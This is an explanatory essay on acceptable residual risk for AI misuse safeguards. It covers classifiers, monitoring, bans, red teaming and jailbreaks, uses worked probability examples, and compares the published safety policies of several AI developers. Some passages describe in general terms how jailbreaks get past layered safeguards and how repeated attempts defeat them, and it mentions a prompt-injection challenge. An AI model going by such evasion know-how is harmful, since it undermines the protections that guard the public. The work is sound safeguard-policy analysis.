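# Acceptable residual risk for AI misuse safeguards: large reductions in attack success versus near-zero rates

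## What a target for misuse safeguards is

Misuse safeguards are measures that stop or deter people from using an AI model to cause harm. Companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI put them on their models because a model that helps a programmer find a bug can also help someone break into a hospital's network, and one that explains vaccine research can also help someone work on a weapon. No known set of safeguards stops every attempt, so someone has to decide how many successful attempts are tolerable, and for which kinds of harm. A target is that decision expressed in a testable form.

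### The layers

The UK AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, sorts safeguards by function in its *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. System safeguards prevent people with access to a model from getting harmful behaviour out of it, access safeguards keep such people off the system, and maintenance safeguards keep the other safeguards working as attackers learn. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) give a detailed example for a hypothetical developer, with the layers of safeguards they expected real companies to use.

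In refusal training, the developer trains the model to decline certain requests. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, this training changes the model's surface behaviour but leaves the underlying capability intact, so an unusually worded request can still elicit it.

Classifiers are separate, usually smaller AI systems that check a model's inputs and outputs. An input classifier judges each request before the model answers, and an output classifier judges the answer, alongside the request, before the user gets it. Both can miss attacks and block legitimate requests. The share of legitimate requests that a safeguard blocks is its false positive rate. Developers can accept a higher false positive rate in order to miss fewer attacks. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it deliberately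 made this trade for Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026. The classifiers have what the company calls a "safety margin", blocking a wide range of cybersecurity requests that are probably harmless.

Monitoring works more slowly. The developer keeps logs, searches them for patterns that no single message would reveal, and bans users based on what it finds. In the design by Clymer and colleagues, a user who keeps making suspicious requests gets a temporary suspension, then a warning, then a ban, and in the worst cases a human reviewer reports the user to the authorities. Identity checks make it harder for a banned user to return under a new name. The developer in this design also pays for reports of new attacks and retrains its model and classifiers on them every 24 hours.

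Access limits can also differ between groups of users. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, but Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and limited Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted partners who do defensive security work.

Nearly all of this applies only when the developer runs the model on its own computers, so a target for a hosted model does not carry over to one that users can download. The UK AI Security Institute considers system, access and maintenance safeguards largely infeasible once a developer publishes the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Users can also retrain the downloaded model to stop refusing requests.

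### One request, followed through

A user with little hacking experience might want ransomware, which is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The user first needs an account. If the service asks only for an email address, the user can get one even after a ban.

Suppose a user openly makes a harmful request, and the input classifier blocks and logs it. The safeguards have worked. The user then disguises the request as ordinary office work, and the classifier lets it through. The model may still refuse because of its training. If it answers, the output classifier has a better chance of catching the misuse than the input classifier did, because it can judge the answer. If that check also fails, the text reaches the user, and most tests would count the attack as a success.

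A harmful answer that gets past the safeguards has not yet led to a crime with a victim. The provider may still find the conversation in a later search of its logs and close the user's account. One answer is also rarely enough. To make money from malware, for example, the user needs working code, a way to deliver it and a way to collect the money. That takes more requests, and each has to get through the same checks.

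Developers call this arrangement defence in depth. If three checks each let through one bad request in ten, and their errors are independent, only one in a thousand gets past all three. In practice, the errors are not that independent, because a disguised request that gets past one classifier may well get past the next. That is a good reason to test the layers together as well as individually.

### Jailbreaks, red teams and what remains

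The disguised request in the example is a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one specific behaviour, while a universal jailbreak is a single technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, compares a universal jailbreak to a recipe that consistently yields accurate harmful information, as opposed to a model saying something toxic once. The difference matters because the ransomware user would have to find a new narrow jailbreak for the next step of the plan, but could use the same universal jailbreak for every step.

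Studies differ on what counts as a universal jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues use a strict definition, under which the technique must be automatic, or trivial for a person to carry out, and must produce the response that unrestricted access would give. Anthropic requires only that a prompt unblock an entire class of harmful behaviours. Two testers could therefore disagree about whether the same technique is a universal jailbreak, so a target that uses the term has to define it.

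Red teaming is the practice of having people attack the safeguards on the developer's behalf and report what works. The simplest summary of the results is the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts in a given test that obtain the harmful answer sought. Clymer and colleagues prefer to plot a curve for each tester, showing the number of harmful requests fulfilled against the time spent evading safeguards. This measures how much time, money or skill an attacker needs to evade them.

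An attack success rate depends on the test and on which safeguards were active during it. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research institute GovAI, observes that today's evaluations concentrate on model-level safeguards and do not cover everything else, such as access controls and monitoring after release. A published rate can therefore overstate how vulnerable a service is if bans would have stopped the attackers sooner, or understate it if the testers had less time or skill than real attackers will have.

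Decision-makers ultimately care about residual risk, the expected harm that remains once safeguards are in place. It is roughly the number of serious attempts, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the harm a successful attempt causes. Safeguards mostly reduce the chance of success, though they also deter some attempts.

### Two standards

A reduction target requires safeguards to cut the number of successful attacks by a stated factor, such as twenty, from a stated baseline. A near-zero target requires success in a named class of harm to be so rare that even persistent attackers should expect to fail.

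The two can sound like a weaker and a stronger version of one demand. Some invented numbers show how far apart they are. Suppose that 80 of every 100 attempts succeed against a model, and that new classifiers bring this down to 4. The developer has met a twentyfold target. But an attacker who tries fifty times, with the same 4% chance each time, will get through at least once with a probability of about 87%. To hold that attacker to a 1% chance overall, the developer would need a success rate of about 0.02% per attempt, which is a cut of roughly four thousand times from where it started. (Real attempts aren't independent draws like these. Attackers learn from each refusal, which makes things worse for the developer, and bans end some campaigns early, which helps.)

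Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers of 2025, filters that held off universal jailbreaks through thousands of hours of red teaming, are the usual example of a large reduction in attack success. A near-zero rate is harder to define, and it still allows some attacks to succeed. Davies reported in December 2025 that every leading model his team had tested could still be broken, though getting past the safeguards took about five hours of work for biological misuse, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. Newer models cost more to break. The research group FAR.AI, in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, although AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports that someone has found one for GPT-5.6 Sol, either before or after FAR.AI's finding.

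Anthropic doesn't promise to prevent every jailbreak. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the aim as making jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive to produce, with monitoring to catch the ones that work. This is closer to a near-zero target than to a reduction target, but it is measured by the attacker's cost, which can't be converted into a success rate. The choice of standard has consequences. The statement concerns export controls that took Fable 5 offline for nearly three weeks in June 2026 over what Anthropic considered a single narrow jailbreak.

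One developer can apply different standards to different requests. Anthropic intends Fable 5's cyber classifiers to block every request for ransomware or for help sabotaging power and water systems. It expects them to allow many requests to find software flaws that other models could find, and it does not apply them to ordinary fraud and scams.

### Limits on harm, on capability and on success

Much confusion about safeguard targets comes from treating three different limits as one.

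A risk threshold limits how likely and how severe a harm may be. The top-level claim in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues is that expected large-scale harm stays below a threshold T, which a developer could express in deaths a year or in money. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has to add safeguards. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* describes the common one in biology as the point where a model significantly helps people with little scientific training to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat. A limit on the attack success rate applies to the safeguards themselves when they are tested.

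Developers mostly work with capability thresholds, and there is a decent argument for doing so. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes risk thresholds as more principled but harder to evaluate reliably. It recommends that companies define a tolerable risk, use it to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. But a capability threshold doesn't determine whether a model's safeguards are good enough. In the process described by Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a model first crosses a capability threshold, and the developer then decides whether it is acceptable to deploy with its safeguards on. By then the model's capability is already established, so the decision depends on how well the safeguards hold and how much harm occurs despite them.

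Meeting one of these limits guarantees nothing about the others:

- A developer can respect a capability limit and miss a harm limit, because a model too weak to help with any weapon can still write messages for thousands of fraudsters.
- A developer can meet a success-rate limit and miss a harm limit, because 1% of a million attempts is ten thousand successes.
- A developer can miss a success-rate limit and meet a harm limit, because a model that gives way to every jailbreak adds little if its answers are no better than a search engine's.
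- A developer can cross a capability limit and still meet a harm limit, if only a few well-vetted users ever get access.

The search-engine case depends on marginal risk, the harm a model adds beyond what people could already do with other tools. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that developers use the idea inconsistently, with different baselines. The choice of baseline can determine whether a model's added risk looks acceptable. If each company compares its model with whatever its competitors have already released, each increase looks small while the total risk grows, a pattern the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep". A fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2023, prevents that, but it can hold back a careful developer while less careful ones go ahead.

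### The decisions, in order

The UK AI Security Institute advises developers to state what their safeguards must achieve, and against whom, before they list the safeguards or collect evidence. A person setting a target can follow the same logic:

1. Name the class of harm and the attacker. Clymer and colleagues, for instance, consider a novice with less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks on the attempt. A state weapons programme would need a different target.
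2. Find out what the developer's own policy and the law already require for that class.
3. Decide how much harm is tolerable, in what unit, and whether to count all of it or only what the model adds to a stated baseline.
4. Choose a reduction target or a near-zero target. A reduction target needs a factor and a starting point, and a near-zero target needs a level of persistence that attackers should not be able to overcome.
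5. Choose what to count: attempts, harmful requests fulfilled, hours of work or dollars.
6. Settle what evidence will be enough, including who does the testing, for how long, and with which layers switched on.
7. Work out the price in false positives, money and delay. If it is too high, go back to the third and fourth decisions and change them openly.
8. Decide before release which discoveries would break the target, and how fast the developer must respond. Clymer and colleagues allow one month in their example, and say that the figure is arbitrary.

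## Which harms call for a large reduction and which for a near-zero rate

The right standard depends on how the harm comes about. Some harms add up one success at a time, so halving the number of successes roughly halves the damage. Others do nearly all their damage the first time an attacker gets through, and there it helps little to cut the number of successes unless the likely number is zero. Many real cases fall somewhere between the two. Five questions help to place them:

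1. How many successful answers does the harm need? A single fraudulent message can cheat a victim. A weapon takes a long series of steps, and someone who gets help with one step still has to manage the others.
2. How severe is the harm, and can anyone undo it? A bank can refund a stolen payment, but nobody can recall a pathogen that has started to spread.
3. What could the attacker get elsewhere? Blocking an answer prevents little harm if a search engine or a rival model gives the same one.
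4. How much time is there to notice and respond? A provider can close an account halfway through a month-long project. It can't do much about a harm that is complete when the answer appears.
5. How much legitimate use would a block destroy?

The first, second and fourth questions determine whether a near-zero rate is needed. The third is about how much good a safeguard can do, and the fifth is about how much it burdens everyone else. The answers often conflict, so the questions don't work as a checklist with a passing score.

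### One success rate, two outcomes

Suppose scammers try a million times a year to get a model's help, and each success earns them $100. (All the numbers are invented.) If 80% of attempts succeed, victims lose $80 million. If new safeguards cut the attack success rate to 4%, the loss falls to $4 million. Another twentyfold cut, to 0.2%, would save a further $3.8 million. That saving is still worth having, but it is a twentieth of what the first cut saved, and the extra blocked requests could easily cost honest users more.

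The twentyfold cut that saved the scam victims $76 million does much less against an attacker who needs only one success and is willing to try 100 times. If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1−(1−p)^n. At 80% per try, the attacker is practically certain to succeed. At 4% per try, the chance is still 98%, a drop of about two percentage points.

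Keeping an attacker's overall chance of success under 1% across 100 tries requires a success rate of about 0.01% per try, or one in ten thousand. When the chances are this small, the required rate is approximately the tolerable overall chance divided by the number of tries. That number should include every attacker's tries. If fifty such attackers each have a 1% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 39%. Holding the whole group to 1% would require a rate of about two in a million per try.

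The scam calculation also has a weakness, because it assumes that the number of attempts stays at a million. At a 4% success rate, a scammer needs an average of 25 tries to get one success, up from 1.25. If a try costs a cent or two and failing has no other consequence, the scammer can keep trying. Twenty million attempts at 4% bring the loss back to $80 million. Lowering the success rate per attempt reduces harm only if something else, such as account bans, limits how often people can try.

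### When tries are linked, or one answer is not enough

Real attempts aren't independent, which can make the risk higher or lower than independence would imply. Suppose the 4% average comes from 100 attackers, four of whom have a jailbreak that always works while the other 96 always fail. An attacker picked at random then has a 4% chance of success, however many times they try, instead of the 98% chance they would have if attempts were independent. But the four who succeed get every answer they ask for. A test that reports only the average rate can't distinguish this case from one with independent attempts.

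An attacker might also start at the apparently safe rate of 0.01% per try and improve with practice, so that the chance of success doubles after every ten tries. The overall chance over 100 tries is then about 65%, compared with 1% if the rate stayed constant. Developers can measure how quickly success grows with repeated attempts, and they should do so before relying on the formula.

The earlier a provider bans an attacker, the higher the success rate per try it can accept. If the provider reliably bans an attacker after ten tries, a success rate of 0.1% per try is low enough to hold the overall chance of success to 1%. That is ten times the rate it could accept if the attacker had 100 tries. This works only if the attacker can't come back with a new account.

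The acceptable success rate also depends on how many answers the harm requires. Suppose an attacker needs ten different answers and each try has a 4% chance of success. With 100 tries per answer, the attacker has about an 84% chance of getting all ten, so requiring many steps is not much protection by itself. With only 20 tries per answer, the chance falls to about 0.3%, so a long project is hard to complete if the provider also limits retries. A universal jailbreak removes this protection because one technique then works for all ten steps.

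### Scams and child sexual abuse material

Scams mostly call for a large reduction in attack success rather than a near-zero rate. One successful message may be enough to cheat one victim, but each further victim takes another message or conversation. Some people permanently lose their savings, which is serious, but no single success does that to thousands of people at once. Scammers can also write their own messages or use a different model, and a campaign usually runs long enough for someone to spot it. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) includes scams and fraud among the operations the company found and disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

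A filter strict enough to stop every scam would also block a lot of honest sales writing, because a fraudulent offer often differs from a real one only in being false. This favours aiming for a large reduction in attack success rather than a near-zero rate, and using bans to limit the number of attempts.

Scams can still be a serious harm. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) lists the cyber thresholds of its member companies, and Meta's include widespread economic damage from fraud and scams carried out at scale, alongside automated break-ins to well-protected corporate networks. The Forum leaves open how to treat help that adds up across many novice attackers, as opposed to help that lets one actor carry out a single large attack. Fraud falls in the first group. It can belong on a developer's list of extreme risks and still call for a reduction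 target rather than a near-zero rate, because its severity comes from the total harm across many attacks.

Child sexual abuse material calls for a near-zero rate. The output is itself the harm, so a single successful attack does damage, and there is no later step at which anyone could intervene. Copies of an image can circulate for the rest of a child's life. Blocking production of the material prevents almost no legitimate use, provided that the safeguard doesn't also block a teacher asking about the signs of grooming or a survivor writing about what happened.

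Only the third question favors a less strict standard, since offenders can run image models without safeguards on their own computers. That argument is weaker here than it is for weapons information. Someone who could have found a recipe in a library gains little from getting it from a model, but each new abuse image of a child does further harm, even if others already exist.

So this class calls for a near-zero rate, but the harm also adds up across attempts. A million attempts at a 0.01% success rate would still produce a hundred images. As well as setting a target that protects against a single persistent attacker, the developer has to limit the total by finding and removing the people who keep trying.

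### Chemical and biological weapons

Severity matters most for mass-casualty weapons, and an attack with one can't be undone. However, Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) assumes that people without expertise would need dozens of queries over weeks or months to make any progress on such a weapon. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), experts the company consulted described the work as knowledge-intensive, prone to failure and full of bottlenecks. The safeguards are therefore not meant to block single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula of a known nerve agent, though in practice they often do.

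If that is right, the near-zero target should apply to sustained help with a weapon rather than to each individual answer. A safeguard could let through a few answers in a hundred and still meet that target, as long as nobody can reliably get the whole series of answers.

Some evidence suggests that the whole series is much harder to get. In a public challenge, Anthropic asked people to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a model guarded by classifiers. Of the 339 who got past the classifiers on the first question, four answered all eight. This is roughly what would happen if slightly under half of the remaining participants dropped out at each further question. Some of them presumably lost interest or ran out of time, so the figures exaggerate how well the classifiers worked. The classifiers that the company later used in its products were also smaller than those in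 the challenge and tuned to block fewer legitimate requests.

The assumption that an attacker needs dozens of queries may be wrong. Anthropic acknowledges that a non-expert might quickly get a good plan from the model and then spend months carrying it out without further help. It considers this less likely, left it out of its main analysis, and says its protection against such threats is weaker. This is probably the most important uncertainty in the domain for anyone setting a target. In the quick-plan case, a few answers are enough to enable the harm, the provider has little time to notice, and the strict calculation for a single success applies. Given the stakes, it would be risky to set the target as if long projects were the only danger.

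Strict biology safeguards burden biologists by blocking some of their harmless requests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes a classifier that blocks clearly harmful requests, requests that could serve good or bad ends, and an extra margin of requests that are very likely harmless. Anthropic later adjusted the classifier to block many fewer harmless requests.

A near-zero rate also applies only to the traffic that the safeguards check. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap that Anthropic disclosed in a risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the company's bioweapon classifiers did not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms. Roughly 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, in many cases without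 screening that could have kept a dangerous user out. Even years of test attacks on the public service might not have revealed the gap.

### Cyber offence, sorted request by request

Cybersecurity doesn't fit a single target, because the same skill serves both sides and the possible harm runs from a defaced website to a failed power grid. Anthropic therefore trains the classifiers on Fable 5 to sort cyber requests into four categories:

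| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware; sabotage of power, water or medical devices | Block everything | Attackers gain far more than defenders |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised break-ins to test security); writing exploits; finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block, until the company has better ways to limit access to known good actors | The same work is legitimate or criminal depending on who does it and with what permission |
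| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but still block a large fraction as a safety margin | Use tends towards defence |
| Benign use | Debugging; installing patches; responding to an incident; taking malware apart to study it | Allow, so that any block is probably an error | Little or no chance of abuse |

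The line around prohibited use mostly follows the answers to the second and fifth questions. The company admits that defenders regularly use some prohibited techniques, such as evading detection software, but it blocks them anyway because they can do so much harm and appear so often in real attacks. High-risk requests are harder to classify, because a hired tester and an attacker may type the same words, and nothing in the text shows which of them has permission. Checking who the user is would help more than a better filter, since the developer could then keep attack success near zero for unvetted users while giving vetted professionals full help.

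Anthropic's treatment of requests to find software flaws depends on what attackers could get elsewhere. If widely available models can already find a flaw, Anthropic wants Fable 5 to find it too, so that someone can fix it. If no other model can, the company tries to block the request. As rival models improve, the same requests will move from the high-risk category to the low-risk one. Reclassifying them is sensible for any single decision, but it makes a target hard to compare from one year to the next unless the developer records where the line between the categories was.

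Sorting requests by risk also affects how to read a test result. A test might include 900 low-risk requests, of which 270 get through, and 100 prohibited requests, of which none do, for an overall attack success rate of 27%. If the next version lets through 90 low-risk requests and five prohibited ones, the overall rate falls to 9.5% even though the service has become more dangerous. Each category therefore needs its own rate. In the low-risk category, a request that gets through often just helps a defender.

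The time available to respond also varies within the domain. A company with good backups can recover from ransomware in days or weeks, and a software maker can patch a flaw once it knows about it, but sabotage of a medical device may leave no time to respond.

### "99% is a failing grade"

Some security engineers reject any attack success rate as tolerable. The programmer Simon Willison (2022) argued in *You can't solve AI security problems with more AI* that a protection that works 99% of the time is no good against attackers who set out to find the other 1%. He was writing about prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that an AI application will read, such as an email, so that the application follows them.

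Willison has a precedent for asking for more. In SQL injection, an older attack, someone types database commands into a form on a website. Programmers can prevent it with parameterised queries, which keep whatever the user types separate from the commands. Willison points out that this works every time if programmers apply it correctly, and that if they missed a place, applying it there restores full protection. If the defence worked only 99% of the time, nothing that relies on such a database would be safe.

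The opposing view draws on older kinds of engineering. *The Economist* had suggested that AI engineers learn from the Victorians, who couldn't trust the quality of their iron and so built structures much stronger than they needed to be. Willison (2025), in *How to stop AI's "lethal trifecta"*, mostly accepted this approach for unpredictable software but not for security, where "99% is a failing grade". Unlike the load on a bridge, an attacker can search for the weakest point. Repeated attempts also support Willison's view, since an attacker with a 1% chance per try and 100 independent tries succeeds at least once 63% of the time.

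Willison's argument doesn't apply to misuse without changes. Willison (2024) complains that people confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, and he told the analyst firm RedMonk that prompt injection affects the applications people build on language models, not the models directly. An application's designer can often eliminate the danger by removing a capability. For example, an assistant that can't send data out can't leak it to an attacker. A developer worried about misuse rarely has that option, because the danger is in the model's answers, which are what the developer sells. The nearest equivalents are to leave the dangerous knowledge out of the model or to withhold the model from the public.

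Judged by the five questions, the 99% argument is strong when one success is enough to cause the harm, the harm is permanent and nobody has time to react. It is weak for scams, where blocking 99% of a fixed number of attempts prevents 99% of the losses. Even in 2022, Willison acknowledged that 95% might be good enough for some applications, and he suggested having a person check the especially dangerous actions.

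Willison takes the same position in the more recent *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (2026), which reports on a public challenge to make an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 leak a secret by sending it emails. About 6,000 attempts failed. Willison took this as a sign that AI companies' training has made such attacks much harder, but he still advises against any system in which a successful attack could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might succeed. For misuse, the matching advice would be to withhold the few capabilities whose misuse can't be undone, or to give them only to vetted users, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5.

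### When costly and narrow is enough

Anthropic believes full robustness to jailbreaks is "probably impossible". If so, insisting on a zero rate means asking for dangerous models not to be released, which is a coherent position but not a target for safeguards. In its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic also rejected the interpretation that its own policy requires 100% effective protection, because it judged that the drawbacks of the restrictions would far outweigh their benefits.

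For those who tolerate some successful attacks, whether a safeguard is good enough depends on the attacker's resources. Clymer and colleagues point out that experts might settle some cases without an elaborate model, if getting past the safeguards generally takes longer than the time the AI's help would save. A safeguard can meet this condition even if some attackers get past it. The four people who got answers to all eight questions in the chemical weapons challenge each needed at least an estimated 33 hours, and they averaged 50. After getting seven answers, each needed at least three more hours to get the last.

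Anthropic also found that the answers people extracted usually had less detail than those of a model without safeguards. On one question, the extracted answers averaged 5.1 points on the grading scale, compared with 8.6 for the model without safeguards. Part of that gap comes from the rules of the challenge, since people moved on to the next question as soon as they had a passing score. An amateur who can't judge the quality of an answer may waste weeks following a bad one.

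If only narrow jailbreaks are available, an attacker has to find a new one for each step of a project. The model's answers are also only part of what an attacker needs. A would-be poisoner still has to buy materials and use them without an accident, and someone breaking into a computer network still has to avoid the people monitoring it. Where these obstacles are real and there is time for them to take effect, the safeguards don't have to prevent the harm on their own.

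A target set in hours or dollars has to hold for whichever technique in circulation takes the least time or money to use, not just for the average needed to find a new one. A universal jailbreak may take an expert 50 hours to find, but once it is on a public forum, the next user needs only a few minutes. Anthropic treated publicly available universal jailbreaks as the most important threat in 2025, and still singled them out in the section headings of a 2026 risk report. The hypothetical developer in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues watches the black market for this reason and buys any jailbreak whose price falls below what a novice might pay.

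Cost also deters some attackers much more than others. A cost of a few thousand dollars would stop most people with a grudge, but it is a minor expense for a gang that expects millions from a ransomware attack.

The argument that a large reduction is enough fails almost completely for child sexual abuse material, because a narrow jailbreak that produces one image does the full harm. For biological weapons, the argument depends on the claim that amateurs need dozens of answers over weeks. If one good plan is enough, a narrow jailbreak may be all the attacker needs, the provider may have only one conversation in which to detect the misuse, and most of the protection has to come from the difficulty of the laboratory work.

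## What developers' policies and laws require today

A company deciding how much risk to accept from AI misuse involving weapons or cyberattacks has often already published some standard. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the research nonprofit METR, compares the documents in which twelve companies explain how they will keep severe risks acceptable. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, these policies served as a foundation for laws in the European Union, California and New York. The policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI concern severe or large-scale harm, so they offer little guidance on everyday scams or child sexual abuse material.

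A company can breach its safeguards policy by skipping a procedure it promised or by running safeguards that work less well than it promised. A skipped procedure is easy to recognise, but weak safeguards can be shown to breach the policy only if the company promised something specific enough to check against test results. Few such promises remained by late 2026.

### Anthropic

Anthropic's standard used to be close to a near-zero target. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its protections kept the risk "below acceptable levels". A model that could help people who had basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons needed AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which had to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question". Anthropic had to show through red teaming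 that attackers with realistic resources were highly unlikely to consistently get dangerous help that went well beyond what other tools offered.

That standard allowed an occasional dangerous answer, but a red team that could get such answers week after week would have shown that the safeguards fell short. Anthropic never defined "highly unlikely" or "consistently" numerically, so reviewers could disagree about how often attacks could succeed before the safeguards failed. The consequence of failing was clearer. According to GovAI, Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time.

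Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. It argued that the overall danger depends on every developer, and that if a careful company paused while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace. The policy, which reached version 3.4 in July, therefore distinguishes between what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors and what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic doesn't commit to following those recommendations on its own.

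For known types of chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic's policy recommends that a developer make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using its products or stealing its models. This will probably require a strong case that the safeguards are difficult to "reliably, sustainably circumvent" with jailbreaks. This standard is close to a near-zero target because it concerns what a persistent attacker can achieve over time. Anthropic expects to meet it continuously but won't guarantee that, since attackers keep adapting.

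Anthropic's own plan includes an easier commitment to test, which is to keep classifiers "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers", along with red teaming, access controls and payments for people who report jailbreaks. Anthropic would breach this commitment if a fair test showed that its current classifiers were easier to beat than the original ones. But the early classifiers came in more than one version, and the policy doesn't specify a test for comparing old with new. Before alleging a breach, an outsider would have to establish which version is the baseline and how to make the comparison.

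The policy has a separate threshold for new kinds of weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model instead of recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise need. Anthropic suggests judging what the team would otherwise need as if the best AI models available were those of 2023, a fixed baseline that avoids risk creep. It recommends that developers at this threshold make even well-resourced attackers unlikely to jailbreak a model reliably. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of requests, but its plan doesn't commit it to withstanding such attackers.

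The policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, so the narrow jailbreak that led to Fable 5's suspension in June 2026 probably would not have breached the policy, however serious the US government thought the jailbreak was.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. If the decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar dangers, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board, must also approve it. The company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on the risk left after safeguards and whether the benefits justify it.

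When an employee reports a possible violation, Anthropic investigates, corrects what it confirms, and tells the board if there is a material safety risk, but it does not have to tell the public. About once a year an outside reviewer checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether the results were safe enough. Under these rules, a gap like the 133 million contractor exchanges that ran without bioweapon classifiers leads to disclosure and correction rather than an automatic pause. The remaining commitments to delay a model depend on competitors. For example, if Anthropic is clearly first to build a model that can automate AI research, it will wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.

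### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels, High and Critical. Under it, the company can't deploy a model with a High capability until its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. A model with a Critical capability needs such safeguards during development as well. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

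That definition sets how bad an outcome must be, but OpenAI gives no figure for how unlikely it must become. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, objects that the sections on safeguards generally leave out the level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The criticism is fair as far as test results go, because no attack success rate would by itself contradict OpenAI's claim to have minimised the risk sufficiently. The procedure is more definite, and deploying a High model without following it would be a clear breach. A group of OpenAI staff called the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process.

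OpenAI also reserves the right to "adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (quoted in Fortune, 2025). It promised to announce any such change and to keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Even so, safeguards that fell short of OpenAI's standard could later meet it because a competitor had released a system with weaker ones.

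In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. OpenAI was still using it on 1 September, when its *Path to Astra* announced the first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's news page, *Safety*, shows no replacement among its posts from 7 October to 9 November.

On 18 November, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, an account of its safeguards from training to public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, describes a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before each new stage of use. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model. After release, reviewers and AI agents search across accounts for people misusing it. OpenAI investigates any failed safeguard, whether or not it caused harm, and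 discloses the failure where it considers that possible and appropriate. These commitments make it easier to judge whether OpenAI responded properly to a jailbreak, but they don't set a limit on how many jailbreaks may succeed.

Google DeepMind also starts from capability thresholds, and version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) commits it to identifying them. Under the 2025 versions, a model that reached a threshold could go on general release only after a corporate governance body judged its safety case adequate. A successful jailbreak would have mattered only if it undermined the safety case, and Google itself would have decided whether it did. According to an outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the newer version improves on earlier ones with stricter security but still relies on internal judgment, with limited external accountability.

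### xAI's one in twenty

For a time, under its framework of 30 December 2025, xAI made deployment conditional on a model answering fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries (xAI, 2025). The queries came from an internal set of biology and chemistry questions that xAI had developed with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. A measured rate of 5% or more would have been a breach, so compliance did not depend on how one interpreted a word like "sufficiently".

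The number limited the share of answered questions on one test and nothing else:

- It didn't limit the danger of the answers. On a set of 200 restricted questions, a model could answer nine and pass, even if all nine concerned the hardest step in making a weapon.
- It didn't limit what a persistent attacker could get. With an independent 5% chance per try, 14 tries would give better than even odds of at least one answer.
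- It didn't cover cyberattacks, for which xAI relied on training its models to refuse openly criminal requests.
- It set no limit on blocked harmless questions, although the test set contained harmless ones too.

*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique of the framework's earlier August 2025 version, pointed out that xAI also hadn't specified whether the limit applied with or without jailbreaks. The difference matters a great deal, because passing a test of plainly worded questions shows only that the model usually refuses when someone asks openly, which a determined attacker won't do. The critique added that xAI hadn't said whether it met the limit, and called thresholds of this kind "near-meaningless".

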